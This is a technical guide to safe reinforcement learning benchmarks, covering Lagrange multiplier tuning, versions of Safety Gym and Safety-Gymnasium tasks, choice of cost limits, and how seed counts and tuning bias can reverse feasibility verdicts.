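As an example, the following procedure uses the approximate figures for PointGoal1, where an agent that ignores cost incurs a cost of about 50 per episode. It assumes that the code balances the two gradients, since a good λ for unbalanced code may be very different.

1. Train the plain base learner and record its episodic cost. The excess $E$ over the limit sets the scale for all the gains. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, $E$ is about 25. If the plain learner is already under the limit, there is nothing to tune.
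2. Train with λ fixed at 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, using three seeds each, and estimate the λ at which cost crosses the limit. Spoor and colleagues found 2.31 with a far denser sweep. Fifteen runs are enough for a rough value.
3. Set the integral gain so that a steady excess of $E$ would build up this λ in about 50 updates. That gives $K_I$ = 2.31 / (50 × 25), or about 0.002. If the code uses Adam, the equivalent learning rate is 2.31 / 50, or about 0.05.
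4. Set the proportional gain so that an excess of $E$ contributes about half the required λ, which makes $K_P$ about 0.05. Leave $K_D$ at zero unless cost still overshoots early in training. These values are close to the 0.001 and 0.1 that Stooke and colleagues used on the same task.
5. Start λ at 0 if violations during training don't matter, and near the estimated value if they do. Set the upper bound to about five times that value, and check in the code that the bound is active.
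6. Try $K_I$ at a third and at three times the calculated value. Compare the runs by return and by the sum of their violations over all epochs, because a final average can hide a cycle.
7. Repeat from step 2 for every new cost limit, and give the baselines the same search.

The number of updates in step 3 is a judgement call. Fifty is 10% of a 500-epoch run, and a group that counts violations during training might choose 20. The paper should list the update rule, its optimiser, the gains, the starting value, the bound, how often λ changes and whether the code balances the gradients.

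A plot of cost and λ on the same time axis, with λ/(1 + λ) below it, is enough to recognise the common failures.

When λ adapts too slowly, cost stays above the limit for much of the run, and λ may still be rising when training stops. If the run is long enough, cost eventually falls well below the limit, and then cost and λ oscillate slowly and widely, with λ peaking after cost. Raising $K_I$ or $K_P$, or starting λ closer to the target, fixes this. Extending the run also helps, but then every other method needs the longer run too.

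A λ that changes too fast is harder to notice, because the average cost often looks fine. When this happens, the cost share in the bottom plot jumps between almost 0 and almost 1 every few updates, and return stays well below the return from a fixed λ in step 2. Lowering $K_I$ usually fixes this, but if the jumps follow random changes in measured cost, averaging over more episodes per update is the better fix.

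When λ sits at its upper bound and cost stays over the limit, raising the bound will probably help if it is 1, because cost then has only half the weight in the objective. At a bound of 100, cost already has 99% of the weight, so a higher bound can't do much. In that case, the cost critic may be giving the policy a poor gradient, the code may be comparing costs in the wrong units, or the base learner may be unable to find a policy that meets the limit. Training the agent to minimise cost alone separates the last cause from the others. If cost still doesn't fall below the limit and the critic predicts well, that learner can't meet the limit.

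## Recording the task version

Results tables often shorten a task's name to something like "PointGoal1", which could mean Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 from Safety Gym, SafetyPointGoal1-v0 from Safety-Gymnasium, or a copy of either that the researchers changed. The same policy can have a different return, a different cost or both in each version, so a λ that holds cost at 25 in one may fail to do so in another.

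### From Safety Gym to Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI's Safety Gym was hard to install, partly because mujoco-py needed particular versions of a C compiler. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite directly on MuJoCo and kept the Goal, Button and Push tasks. According to the copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, they also fixed some of Safety Gym's bugs.

Ji and colleagues also adjusted the parameters of the Point and Car robots, which oscillated too much in the original suite. A steadier robot can probably pass closer to a hazard without entering it, which would affect both return and cost. Ji and colleagues give no scores for the robots before the change, so its effect is hard to separate from the other differences between the two suites.

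Published results suggest that the gap between Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium scores depends on the task. Ray and colleagues show their raw Safety Gym scores only as learning curves. For the Car robot, the cost axis ends at 80 on Push1 and at 150 on Push2, which has more hazards. In Safety-Gymnasium, plain PPO had a higher mean cost on the easier level, with 181 on CarPush1 and 47 on CarPush2. On PointGoal1, its return of 26.32 and cost of 48.20 are in the same range as the old curves. The two groups used different code and settings, so the robots may explain only part of the Push result. Either way, a Safety Gym score can't serve as a baseline for a method trained in Safety-Gymnasium.

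The name of a task can also stay the same while its code changes. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium* lists several fixes in the first few releases:

- Version 0.1.1 fixed a bug in the compass, an optional sensor that points to the goal. It also fixed a wrapper that restarts episodes automatically but didn't handle cost.
- Version 0.1.2 fixed a bug in the image observations and changed their default resolution.

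The navigation tasks still have the suffix v0, so a paper that gives the full identifier but not the package version does not show which of these fixes its experiments included.

### Versions 0 and 1 of the velocity tasks

The velocity tasks got a new suffix in release 0.2.0. Their cost is 1 for every step above a speed threshold. For robots that can move in two directions on the ground, the code uses the combined speed, except for Swimmer, where it uses only the forward speed because Swimmer moves by swinging from side to side.

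Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* lists the thresholds for both versions.

| Robot | v0 threshold | v1 threshold | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | +98% |
| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | +2% |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | −40% |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | +37% |
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | +11% |
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | +371% |

Ant's threshold hardly changed, while Swimmer's is almost five times as high in v1. Humanoid is the only robot with a stricter threshold in v1.

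The developers set each threshold at half the top speed of a trained PPO agent. The current page says the agent trained for 1 million steps, but another copy of the page from Safety-Gymnasium says 10 million. The 10 million figure fits the numbers better. HalfCheetah's v1 threshold implies a top speed of about 6.4, and its reward per step is roughly its forward speed. OmniSafe's PPO earned 3,507 after 1 million steps, an average speed of about 3.5, while PPO in Ji and colleagues' main results earned 7,014. Top speed is higher than average speed, so this comparison doesn't establish which training length is correct. The discrepancy only affects people who want to apply the same rule to a new robot, because the thresholds themselves are fixed numbers.

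A new threshold changes the measured cost of an agent that ignores cost, but not its return. For a constrained agent, it also changes the return, because the threshold caps the speed the agent can sustain. In Hopper, the agent earns its forward speed plus 1 for each step it stays upright, minus a tiny penalty for effort. An agent that moves at exactly the threshold speed for 1,000 steps gets a return of about 1,373 in v0 and 1,740 in v1, which is 27% more for the same level of compliance.

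This arithmetic can identify the version behind an unlabelled result. The velocity results in Ji and colleagues' paper have no version suffix, but their CPO agent scored 1,713 on Hopper at a cost of 12. That score is 340 above the v0 ceiling, and 12 steps over the limit could not have added that much, so the task must have been v1. The Swimmer result also indicates v1. Plain PPO scored 121, an average speed of about 0.12, and exceeded the limit on only 171 steps, whereas under v0 it would have exceeded the limit for most of the episode.

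A new method tested on Swimmer v0 can earn a return of at most about 48 while keeping to the limit. It would look far worse than a baseline quoted from v1, where the maximum is about 228.

### Similar names in other packages

Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* has a task called SafetyCarCircle-v0, and Safety-Gymnasium has one called SafetyCarCircle1-v0. In both, the robot earns reward for driving round a circle and incurs cost outside a safe zone. But Gronauer's suite uses the PyBullet engine, which he chose because MuJoCo was proprietary when he began. His Car has four wheels, and the policy sets a target wheel speed and steering angle. Safety-Gymnasium's Car has two driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, and the policy applies a force to each driven wheel. Gronauer's Car is closer to Safety-Gymnasium's Racecar, since both follow the same MIT design.

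The raw returns would reveal a mix-up, because Gronauer's plot for CarCircle runs to 1,000 while PPO earned 21.92 in Ji and colleagues' version. A mix-up would be harder to spot in normalised results. Plain TRPO's cost was 5.49 times the limit on the PyBullet task, and plain PPO's was 8.42 times the limit on the MuJoCo one. From those figures alone, a reader could easily assume that both results came from the same task.

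Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, built another suite on Safety Gym, partly because experimental setups in the literature differ so much. Its obstacles vary in whether the robot can pass through them, whether they move, and whether they move in two dimensions or three. GUARD also changes some familiar robots. Its Humanoid has fixed arms and six controls, compared with 17 in Gymnasium, and its Walker's torso is held at a fixed height. Keeping a Walker upright is much of the difficulty in the usual task, so returns from the two versions measure different skills.

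### Tasks that papers alter

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) introduces CERL, a method that learns a model of the environment and uses it to stay safe during training. The paper tests CERL on Safety Gym's three Point tasks with the standard limit of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, but with more obstacles. It refers readers to its code for the details.

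Safety-Gymnasium's difficulty levels give an idea of how extra obstacles affect results. CarGoal2 is CarGoal1 with more hazards and vases. The table lists return, then cost, as reported by Ji and colleagues.

| Algorithm | CarGoal1 | CarGoal2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 32.57 / 58.91 | 31.59 / 215.74 |
| TRPO-Lag | 27.49 / 27.28 | 3.27 / 47.18 |
| CPO | 26.23 / 40.71 | 3.55 / 32.63 |
| PPO-Lag | 14.57 / 9.84 | 0.59 / 16.81 |

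PPO's objective does not include cost, so its return barely changes while its cost rises by a factor of 3.7. The constrained methods lose 86% to 96% of their return. Adding a few obstacles would have a smaller effect than changing the difficulty by a whole level, but probably in the same direction.

In the CERL paper, As and colleagues report that their CPO baseline satisfied the constraint after about 1.5 million steps. This is puzzling because Ray and colleagues found that CPO failed on virtually all of the Safety Gym tasks, which had fewer obstacles. The CPO code, the observations or the obstacle layout could explain the difference, but the task names aren't enough to tell which one does.

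Differences in observations affect both return and cost, because an agent can only avoid hazards it can detect. In Safety Gym, a user can switch sensors on or off and choose between two kinds of lidar. One traces rays through the scene, and the other calculates the readings from the objects' positions. The second is the default, and Ray and colleagues prefer it because it behaves better for some types of object.

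Switching from lidar to images is a bigger change. CERL learns from images, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of a lidar agent, even on an identical layout. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, argue that agents with partial observations tend to underestimate future cost. Their method gives the critics access to the simulator's full state during training, while the policy still acts on partial observations. They tested it on Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD and report a 136% improvement in performance with 28% more training time. Because the gain comes from extra information used only in training, comparisons should also report what the critics received.

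**Repeated actions.** Simulators usually hold each action for several physics steps. Gymnasium's Hopper holds it for four, according to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, and some researchers add a wrapper that repeats each action more times. The setting can also change between releases, as when a later version of *Bullet-Safety-Gym* set it to 2 in the Drone Run task to make training more stable.

Suppose a robot spends 50 of 1,000 simulator steps in a hazard, in one long crossing, and a wrapper repeats every action twice, so the episode has 500 decisions. If the wrapper adds up the costs, the episodic cost is still 50. If it returns only the cost of the second step, the episodic cost is 25, and an unsafe policy can count as feasible. If the wrapper adds up the costs but the time limit counts decisions instead of simulator steps, the episode lasts twice as long, with about double the return and a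 cost of 100. None of the sources here measures this effect on a safe RL benchmark.

Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe interaction and an aggregate cost, which can be either their sum or a 0-or-1 indicator. Ray and colleagues used the indicator. A robot that is in a hazard and touching a moving obstacle at once incurs a cost of 1 under the indicator and 2 under the sum. The choice doesn't affect the return of an agent that ignores cost, but for an agent that takes cost into account, the same limit is stricter under the sum. Ending the episode at the first hazard, as in PointGoal1-Hard, changes both return and cost.

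### What identifies a task

Eight items are enough for another group to rebuild a standard task. The table fills them in for the Hopper velocity task.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Package and version | safety-gymnasium 1.2.0 |
| Physics engine and version | MuJoCo, with the exact release number |
| Task identifier | SafetyHopperVelocity-v1 |
| Robot | Hopper from Gymnasium's v4 tasks, unmodified |
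| Observation type | 11 joint positions and velocities, no images |
| Action repeat | 4 physics steps per action, no extra wrapper |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps, or fewer if the robot falls |
| Cost rule | 1 for each step with forward speed above 0.7402 |

The v4 matters because Gymnasium also has a v5 Hopper, and the Safety-Gymnasium tasks build on v4.

A paper that alters a task should give the new version its own name and include its configuration file. Safety Gym builds each environment from a single set of settings for the robot, layout, sensors and constraints, so a paper can print the whole set in an appendix. The appendix should also include the file that describes the robot if anyone edited it.

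### Checking an installed task

The easiest way to check a new implementation is to run the fixed-policy test for a few hundred episodes with a policy that chooses every action uniformly at random. Papers rarely publish results for random policies, so a group may have to ask for them or generate them with the original package. Ray and colleagues designed the four-legged Doggo to stay upright and move under random actions, so the check should work even for that robot.

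Plain PPO takes longer but has published values. The table compares PPO results from Ji and colleagues with TRPO results from OmniSafe's benchmark, listing return first and then cost.

| Task | PPO | TRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1 | 26.32 / 48.20 | 27.20 / 45.88 |
| CarGoal1 | 32.57 / 58.91 | 36.60 / 55.58 |
| PointButton1 | 26.10 / 151.38 | 30.61 / 134.38 |
| CarButton1 | 15.74 / 398.81 | 21.98 / 343.22 |

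The costs differ by at most 14%, even though the learners differ. The returns differ by up to 40%, so cost is the better test of whether two groups used the same task. A new PPO run with a cost within about 20% of these figures is probably using the right task. A cost twice or half as high is worth investigating.

The pattern of the mismatch narrows the search:

- If return matches and cost doesn't, the likely causes are the number of obstacles, the speed threshold or the cost rule.
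- If both are off by the same factor, the episode length or the action repeat is probably different.
- If both are off by different amounts, the robot, the observations or the learner could be responsible. The random policy separates the learner from the other two.

Some published values make poor references. On PointCircle1, Ji and colleagues report a return of 54.57 and a cost of 203 for PPO, compared with a return of 90.87 and a cost of 34 for TRPO-Lag. PPO evidently never learned the task well, so a group whose PPO gets a higher return may still have the right version. On the Push tasks, PPO's returns are around 1 or lower, and Doggo's cost is 32.70 at both difficulty levels, which may be a copying error.

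PPO is also a weak test of the speed thresholds because it exceeded the limit on about 900 or more of 1,000 steps with Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Walker2d. A moderately different threshold would hardly change its cost. Logging the speed and cost at every step of a few episodes is more direct. The threshold lies between the highest speed that had no cost and the lowest speed that had one. On Hopper, that range should contain 0.7402 for v1 and 0.37315 for v0.

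## Setting the cost limit

The usual cost limit of 25 per episode comes from the 2019 Safety Gym study, where Ray and colleagues applied it to all 18 constrained tasks. A single limit suits a study that averages each algorithm's results over many tasks, but the tasks themselves give no particular reason to choose 25. Later work has mostly kept this value. Liu and colleagues call it the default, and SafePO, OmniSafe and CRAX use it as a preset.

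The same cost limit requires very different reductions in cost on different tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, plain PPO has a cost of about 48 on PointGoal1 and 399 on CarButton1. A limit of 25 therefore requires cutting the cost by about half on PointGoal1 and by 94% on CarButton1.

### Limits in use

Three recent papers use cost limits other than 25, for different reasons. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proposes an algorithm for tasks where no violation is acceptable, and runs all ten of its baselines with a limit of 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) infers the cost function from comparisons between pairs of behaviours and sets a separate limit for each task. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano under limits on measures such as actuator power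 and collisions between hands.

| Source | Tasks | Cost limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ray and colleagues | all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks | 25 |
| Stooke and colleagues | DoggoGoal2 | 50 |
| Nangue Tasse and colleagues | PointGoal1-Hard | 0, with 25 also tested |
| Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX tasks | 25 |
| Spoor and colleagues | four navigation tasks | 10 and 25 |
| Spoor and colleagues | four velocity tasks | 25 and 400 |
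| Wagner and colleagues | seven navigation and velocity tasks | 0, with 15 for four baselines |
| Liu and colleagues | eight navigation and velocity tasks | 25, with 15 and 5 on four of them |
| Li and colleagues | HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Humanoid | 5 |
| Li and colleagues | Goal, Push, Button | 20, 35, 40 |
| Xu and colleagues | one piano piece with two to four hands | 14.4 |

These limits aren't all in the same units. The piano piece lasts 720 control steps, so a limit of 14.4 is 0.02 per step, equivalent to 20 in an episode of 1,000 steps. The cost in OmniPiano can also measure any one of three things: whether a violation occurred at a step, what proportion of the joints or actuators broke the rule, or how far they went beyond it. A limit of 14.4 permits different behaviour under each, so Xu and colleagues treat the limit as part of the task's definition, along with the piece, the hands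 and the type of cost.

### What changes when the limit changes

Li and colleagues argue that a uniform limit is often uninformative, because it is too loose to matter on simple tasks and too tight to satisfy on complex ones. To test this, they repeated their experiments with a limit of 20 on every task. The table gives return, then cost, for the two hardest tasks. PPO-Lag trains on the true cost, while the other three methods learn the cost from comparisons. PbCRL is the group's own method.

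| Task and method | Task-specific limit | Limit of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push (35): PPO-Lag | 4.77 / 36.17 | 1.81 / 19.82 |
| Push (35): PbCRL | 3.20 / 34.86 | 1.77 / 20.66 |
| Push (35): PPO-BT | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.90 / 28.21 |
| Push (35): RLSF | 1.07 / 20.05 | 0.73 / 14.42 |
| Button (40): PPO-Lag | 8.96 / 38.25 | 2.62 / 18.50 |
| Button (40): PbCRL | 8.73 / 37.51 | 1.78 / 19.10 |
| Button (40): PPO-BT | 9.01 / 50.78 | 1.97 / 25.72 |
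| Button (40): RLSF | −2.01 / 4.26 | −2.73 / 3.37 |

Li and colleagues conclude that returns fell to near zero and that the methods became indistinguishable. This is fair for the returns on Push, where the top three methods are within 0.13 of each other. But the methods still differ in cost, since PPO-BT exceeds the limit of 20 by 41% on Push and 29% on Button. The limit was achievable, because PPO-Lag met it on both tasks.

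The gap between PbCRL's and PPO-Lag's returns changes with the cost limit. On Button, PbCRL's return is 3% below PPO-Lag's at a limit of 40 and 32% below at 20. On Push, the gap is a third at a limit of 35 and almost zero at 20. The results for the uniform limit have no standard deviations, so some of these gaps may be noise.

On the velocity tasks, the cost limit had little effect on return. Raising it from 5 to 20 increased PPO-Lag's return by 7% on HalfCheetah, 6% on Humanoid and less than 1% on Walker2d.

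Liu and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 15 and then to 5, and report that the advantage of their method, SGPC, grew on several tasks. Walker2d is the clearest case. The table compares the better of their two SGPC variants with the best of five baselines, counting only methods whose mean cost met the limit.

| Limit | Baselines within the limit | Best baseline return | Best SGPC return | SGPC's lead |
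| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 4 of 5 | 2,680 | 2,851 | 6% |
| 15 | 2 of 5 | 1,461 | 2,790 | 91% |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 1,287 | 2,718 | 111% |

SGPC's return barely changes as the cost limit tightens. Its lead grows because the better baselines exceed the tighter limits and drop out of the ranking. TD3-Lag exceeds them by less than 3 units of cost in each case. On PointGoal1, under the same ranking, a baseline has the highest return at all three limits. A paper that tested only Walker2d at a limit of 5, or only PointGoal1 at 25, would give a misleading impression of SGPC.

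The PointGoal1 results also show that the best policy for one limit can come from training with another. SAC-SGPC agents trained for a limit of 25 had a return of 25.6 at a cost of 12.6. They would also satisfy a limit of 15, where they would beat every feasible method trained for it, including SAC-SGPC itself, which earned only 19.4. (The standard deviation of 10.0 for that result suggests that one of the five agents failed outright.)

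A paper has two cost limits, one for training the algorithm and one for judging whether the result is feasible. They are usually equal but can differ. Li and colleagues trained PPO-BT on the Goal task with limits of 18, 15 and 10 while judging it against 20. Its cost fell, but Li and colleagues found that it traded off return against cost less well than PbCRL. If one method gets this kind of safety margin, a fair comparison gives the others the same option.

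### Restrictiveness

Spoor and colleagues measure how restrictive a cost limit is by the slope of the return-cost frontier, $dR/dC$, where $R(C)$ is the highest return available at an expected cost of $C$. Tightening the limit slightly reduces the highest available return more where the frontier is steeper.

The slope is closely related to the Lagrange multiplier. A Lagrangian method with a fixed λ maximises $R(C) - \lambda C$, and at the maximum

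$$\frac{dR}{dC} = \lambda ,$$

so the λ that holds a policy at a given limit is the slope of the frontier there. (In code that rescales the gradients, the logged λ is in different units.) This works only where the curve flattens as cost rises. Where it bends upwards, the same condition marks a minimum, and a fixed λ drives the policy to a lower or higher cost instead of holding it there. Hopper's frontier is flat up to a cost of about 300 and steep beyond, so a limit near 300 would probably be hard for a fixed λ to hit.

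The frontiers are shown as plots, but the gradient-ascent results of Spoor and colleagues give a rough slope for each navigation task. Each slope in the table is the difference in return between the runs with cost limits of 10 and 25, divided by the difference in their measured cost.

| Task | Return, limit 10 | Return, limit 25 | Slope | Return lost by tightening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
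| Circle1 | 42.43 | 41.80 | about 0 | none |
| Goal1 | 6.62 | 22.83 | 0.98 | 71% |
| Button1 | 0.47 | 5.59 | 0.27 | 92% |
| Push1 | 0.59 | 4.38 | 0.23 | 87% |

Goal1 has the steepest slope, but Button1 and Push1 lose a larger share of their return. Reward scales differ between tasks, so the raw slope is useful for comparing limits within one task, and the percentage loss is better for comparing tasks.

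How restrictive a cost limit is also depends on the learning algorithm. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on PointGoal1, TD3-Lag earned a return of 23.5 at a cost of 24.1 and 22.7 at a cost of 4.1, so it lost about 0.04 of return per unit of cost removed. PPO lost about 25 times as much per unit on the same task. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced PPO's return by 71%, while tightening it from 25 to 5 reduced TD3-Lag's by only 3%. The two research groups measured cost differently, one over the last part of training and the other in separate evaluation episodes, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

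Spoor and colleagues recommend a set of limits for each of their eight tasks and advise testing in regions of different restrictiveness. In their own experiments, the limits of 10 and 25 work well on Circle1, where the frontier is steep at 10 and nearly flat at 25. The velocity-task limits of 25 and 400 work less well on Hopper, where both are on or next to steep parts of the frontier, so a third limit of about 100 would be useful. All of these frontiers come from PPO, so a group that uses SAC or TD3 should plot its own before adopting limits based on them.

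### One limit for all tasks, or one for each?

The case for a uniform limit is that researchers could no longer choose the one that favors their own method. On Walker2d, a group could report a lead of 6% or 111% for the same method, depending on the limit it chose, and Spoor and colleagues' results on Push1 reverse between limits of 10 and 25. A uniform limit also allows comparisons between papers, since a result at a limit of 35 can't be compared with one at 25.

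A uniform limit makes some tasks uninformative and can distort comparisons between tasks. Xu and colleagues trained agents to play the same piece with two, three and four hands, under one power allowance and one budget of 14.4. The four-hand agents earned less reward and had more trouble reducing their cost. Xu and colleagues suggest that more hands can make safe learning harder, but note that the comparison doesn't isolate the number of controls. Four hands shared the same power allowance as two, so some of the difficulty may come from the limit.

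Task-specific limits keep each test informative. Li and colleagues raise theirs with task difficulty and call this a standard protocol, but they give no formula to explain why the limit for Push is 35 and not 30 or 40. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a group chose the limit before or after seeing the results. Limits that rise with difficulty also don't work as a safety standard, because a robot that spends 4% of its time in unsafe contact is no safer when its task is harder.

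Testing every method at several limits meets both objections, provided that the group fixes the limits in advance and reports all of them. A reader can then see where a method wins and where it loses, and a limit that is uninformative on one task does less damage because the others remain. A simple rule for choosing them uses only the plain base learner:

1. Train the base learner without a constraint and record its episodic cost.
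2. Take a quarter and a half of that cost as two of the limits.
3. Add 25 if neither is close to it, so that the results still connect to earlier papers.

With PPO, this gives limits of about 12 and 25 on PointGoal1, and 25, 100 and 200 on CarButton1. The new method doesn't affect these limits. Papers should report the base learner's cost next to the limits, because another group's base learner may have a different cost.

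Testing several cost limits takes more compute. At 23 core-hours per run, the average in Spoor and colleagues' study, three methods on eight tasks with ten seeds take about 14 days on a 16-core machine at one limit and 43 days at three, before any retuning of λ. A group without that much compute could test every limit on two tasks with different frontiers, such as Circle1 and Button1, and use only a limit of 25 on the rest.

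Results are best reported separately for each limit. Averaging return across limits gives the most weight to the loosest limit, where returns are highest, and hides violations at tight limits. A plot of measured cost against the limit also helps, because it shows when a method always ends far below the limit, as SAC-SGPC does on PointGoal1. Such a method may be giving up return that the constraint would have allowed.

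### Zero cost and an average budget

Unlike the Lagrangian methods, SB-TRPO aims for policies that never incur any cost. Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit mixes up the statement of the problem with a tuning parameter of the algorithm. A limit of 0 also has the practical advantage of meaning the same thing for discounted and episodic cost, and for episodes of any length.

Standard methods work badly with a cost limit of zero. Cost can't be negative, so the Lagrange multiplier λ never falls under gradient ascent. With SafePO's default learning rate of 0.035, λ could reach about 35 after 1,000 updates, which would give cost 97% of the weight in the objective.

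CPO has a different problem, which Wagner and colleagues illustrate with a two-step example. The reward lies beyond a state with one safe and one unsafe action, so the best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But while the agent still sometimes takes the unsafe action, CPO makes it less likely to enter the state, and later updates never reverse this.

SB-TRPO avoids this by asking for less at each update. If $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost that one update could reach, the new policy must satisfy

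$$J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big).$$

With β = 1, the update must reduce cost as much as possible, as CPO does at a limit of 0. Wagner and colleagues use β = 0.75, which leaves room in each update to improve reward.

Methods are judged by safety probability, the fraction of episodes with no cost, and by safe reward, the mean return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to 0. Four baselines were then rerun with a cost limit of 15. The table gives safe reward, then safety probability, for CPO and for C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. All the navigation tasks are at level 2.

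| Method and limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.99 | 0.33 / 0.79 | 1.6 / 0.68 | 48 / 0.98 |
| CPO, 0 | 0.96 / 0.99 | −1.2 / 0.77 | −1.3 / 0.86 | −3.8 / 0.99 |
| CPO, 15 | 8.3 / 0.54 | 0.24 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.69 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| C-TRPO, 0 | 0.54 / 0.97 | −1.4 / 0.83 | −2.2 / 0.88 | −18 / 0.97 |
| C-TRPO, 15 | 11 / 0.69 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 1.2 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.01 |

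Wagner and colleagues conclude that the looser limit made the baselines much less safe on the easier tasks, such as Car Circle and Swimmer, without substantially improving reward. Car Circle doesn't fit that conclusion, because CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO's safe reward is far higher than C-TRPO's at a limit of 0 but only slightly higher at 15, with almost the same safety probability. SB-TRPO is still safer on Car Circle and Point Push at the looser limit.

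The Swimmer column shows why a single limit can't rank the two kinds of method. An agent allowed to exceed the speed limit on 15 steps per episode has an incentive to use all 15. It then satisfies its constraint but scores 0 on both zero-cost measures. CPO's safety probability of 0.00 is therefore not evidence that it failed to enforce its limit.

It is just as unfair to judge a method that targets zero cost at a limit of 25. SB-TRPO's mean cost on Point Goal was 18, so it would count as feasible under that limit but infeasible under its own target of 0. Since 68% of its episodes had no cost, the other 32% must have averaged about 56. At a limit of 25, its return of 2.4 would be compared with those of methods that use the whole budget, though SB-TRPO provides no direct way to set a positive limit.

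A fair comparison varies each method's setting, the limit for CPO and the Lagrangian methods and β for SB-TRPO, and plots the results on shared axes. Wagner and colleagues varied only β, from 0.6 to 0.9, and found a nearly straight trade-off between reward and safety probability, with the baselines mostly below it. Running the baselines at several limits would turn their single points into curves as well. If a single violation is unacceptable, the horizontal axis should be safety probability. If the application has a real budget, such as a limit on motor wear, the axis should be mean cost. The ranking may differ between the two plots.

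## Counting seeds, tuning effort and training length

Papers usually judge whether a method meets the cost limit from its average cost over three to ten training runs, and a small error in that average can reverse the verdict. Overestimating a method's return by 5% makes it look 5% better than it is, but overestimating its cost by 5% can drop it from first place to last, because the ranking that Ray and colleagues proposed puts every method that breaks the limit below every method that meets it.

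Constrained methods also tend to finish with costs near the limit, where a pass-or-fail result is most likely to reverse. A Lagrangian method adjusts λ to bring cost to the limit, so if the limit is 25, a method that works perfectly ends with a true mean cost of 25. Its measured mean cost will then pass the test about half the time, however many seeds the group runs.

### How often an unsafe method passes

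On SafetyPointButton1, the PID version of PPO-Lag in Spoor and colleagues' study had a standard deviation in cost of 8.39 across ten seeds. Suppose a method has that spread and a true mean cost of 27, so it breaks a limit of 25. The average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $8.39/\sqrt{n}$, and if that average is roughly normally distributed, the chance that it falls under the limit is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{25 - 27}{8.39/\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

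where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With three seeds the standard error is 4.84, the limit lies 0.41 standard errors below the true mean, and the method passes 34% of the time. With ten seeds it still passes 23% of the time.

| Seeds | Standard error | Chance of passing | Margin of a 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8.39 | 41% | none possible |
| 3 | 4.84 | 34% | ±20.8 |
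| 5 | 3.75 | 30% | ±10.4 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 23% | ±6.0 |
| 20 | 1.88 | 14% | ±3.9 |
| 50 | 1.19 | 5% | ±2.4 |

The last column uses Student's t distribution because the group has to estimate the spread from the same few runs.

A safe method with a true mean of 23 fails as often as the unsafe one passes. Two groups that each train the unsafe method with three seeds will reach opposite verdicts 45% of the time. If a paper compares five equally unsafe methods with three seeds each, there is an 87% chance that at least one looks feasible, and the ranking rule would then place it first.

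The standard deviation of 8.39 is uncertain too. Ten runs are compatible with a true value anywhere from about 5.8 to 15.3, which would put the three-seed pass rate between 27% and 41%. The standard deviation also varies by task. In the same study, gradient ascent on PointGoal1 had a standard deviation of 0.56, so ten seeds were enough to show that its mean cost of 25.52 was above 25.

### Seeds and intervals since 2018

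In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues made widely known how much results can vary with the random seed. They trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as though they came from different algorithms.

Three years later, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed that published conclusions based on average scores could change once uncertainty was taken into account. They recommended interval estimates from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs at random, with replacement, and records how much the average varies. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

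The interquartile mean is a poor choice for cost because it drops the agents with the highest costs, which a safety study most needs to report. If eight agents have a cost of 15 and two have a cost of 200, the mean is 52 and the interquartile mean is 15.

Both papers concerned the seeds in the final comparison. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, studied the seeds used to choose settings. They swept the settings of PPO, SAC and DQN (an off-policy algorithm for discrete actions) on ordinary tasks without a cost limit, with five seeds per configuration. The worst value of a setting was within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. They also found that the best settings can depend strongly on the tuning seed, so a group that tunes and tests on the same seeds may pick settings that only suit those seeds.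 Researchers rarely report which seeds they tuned on. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate sets of seeds for tuning and testing, which is standard practice in automated machine learning.

The method with a spread of 8.39 shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a group tries nine configurations with three seeds each, and all nine have a true mean cost of 27. The lowest of the nine averages will be about 7 below the true mean, so the group will choose a configuration that seems to cost about 20. Its expected cost is still 27 if the group retrains it with fresh seeds, but if the group reports the original three runs, an infeasible method appears to have a comfortable safety margin.

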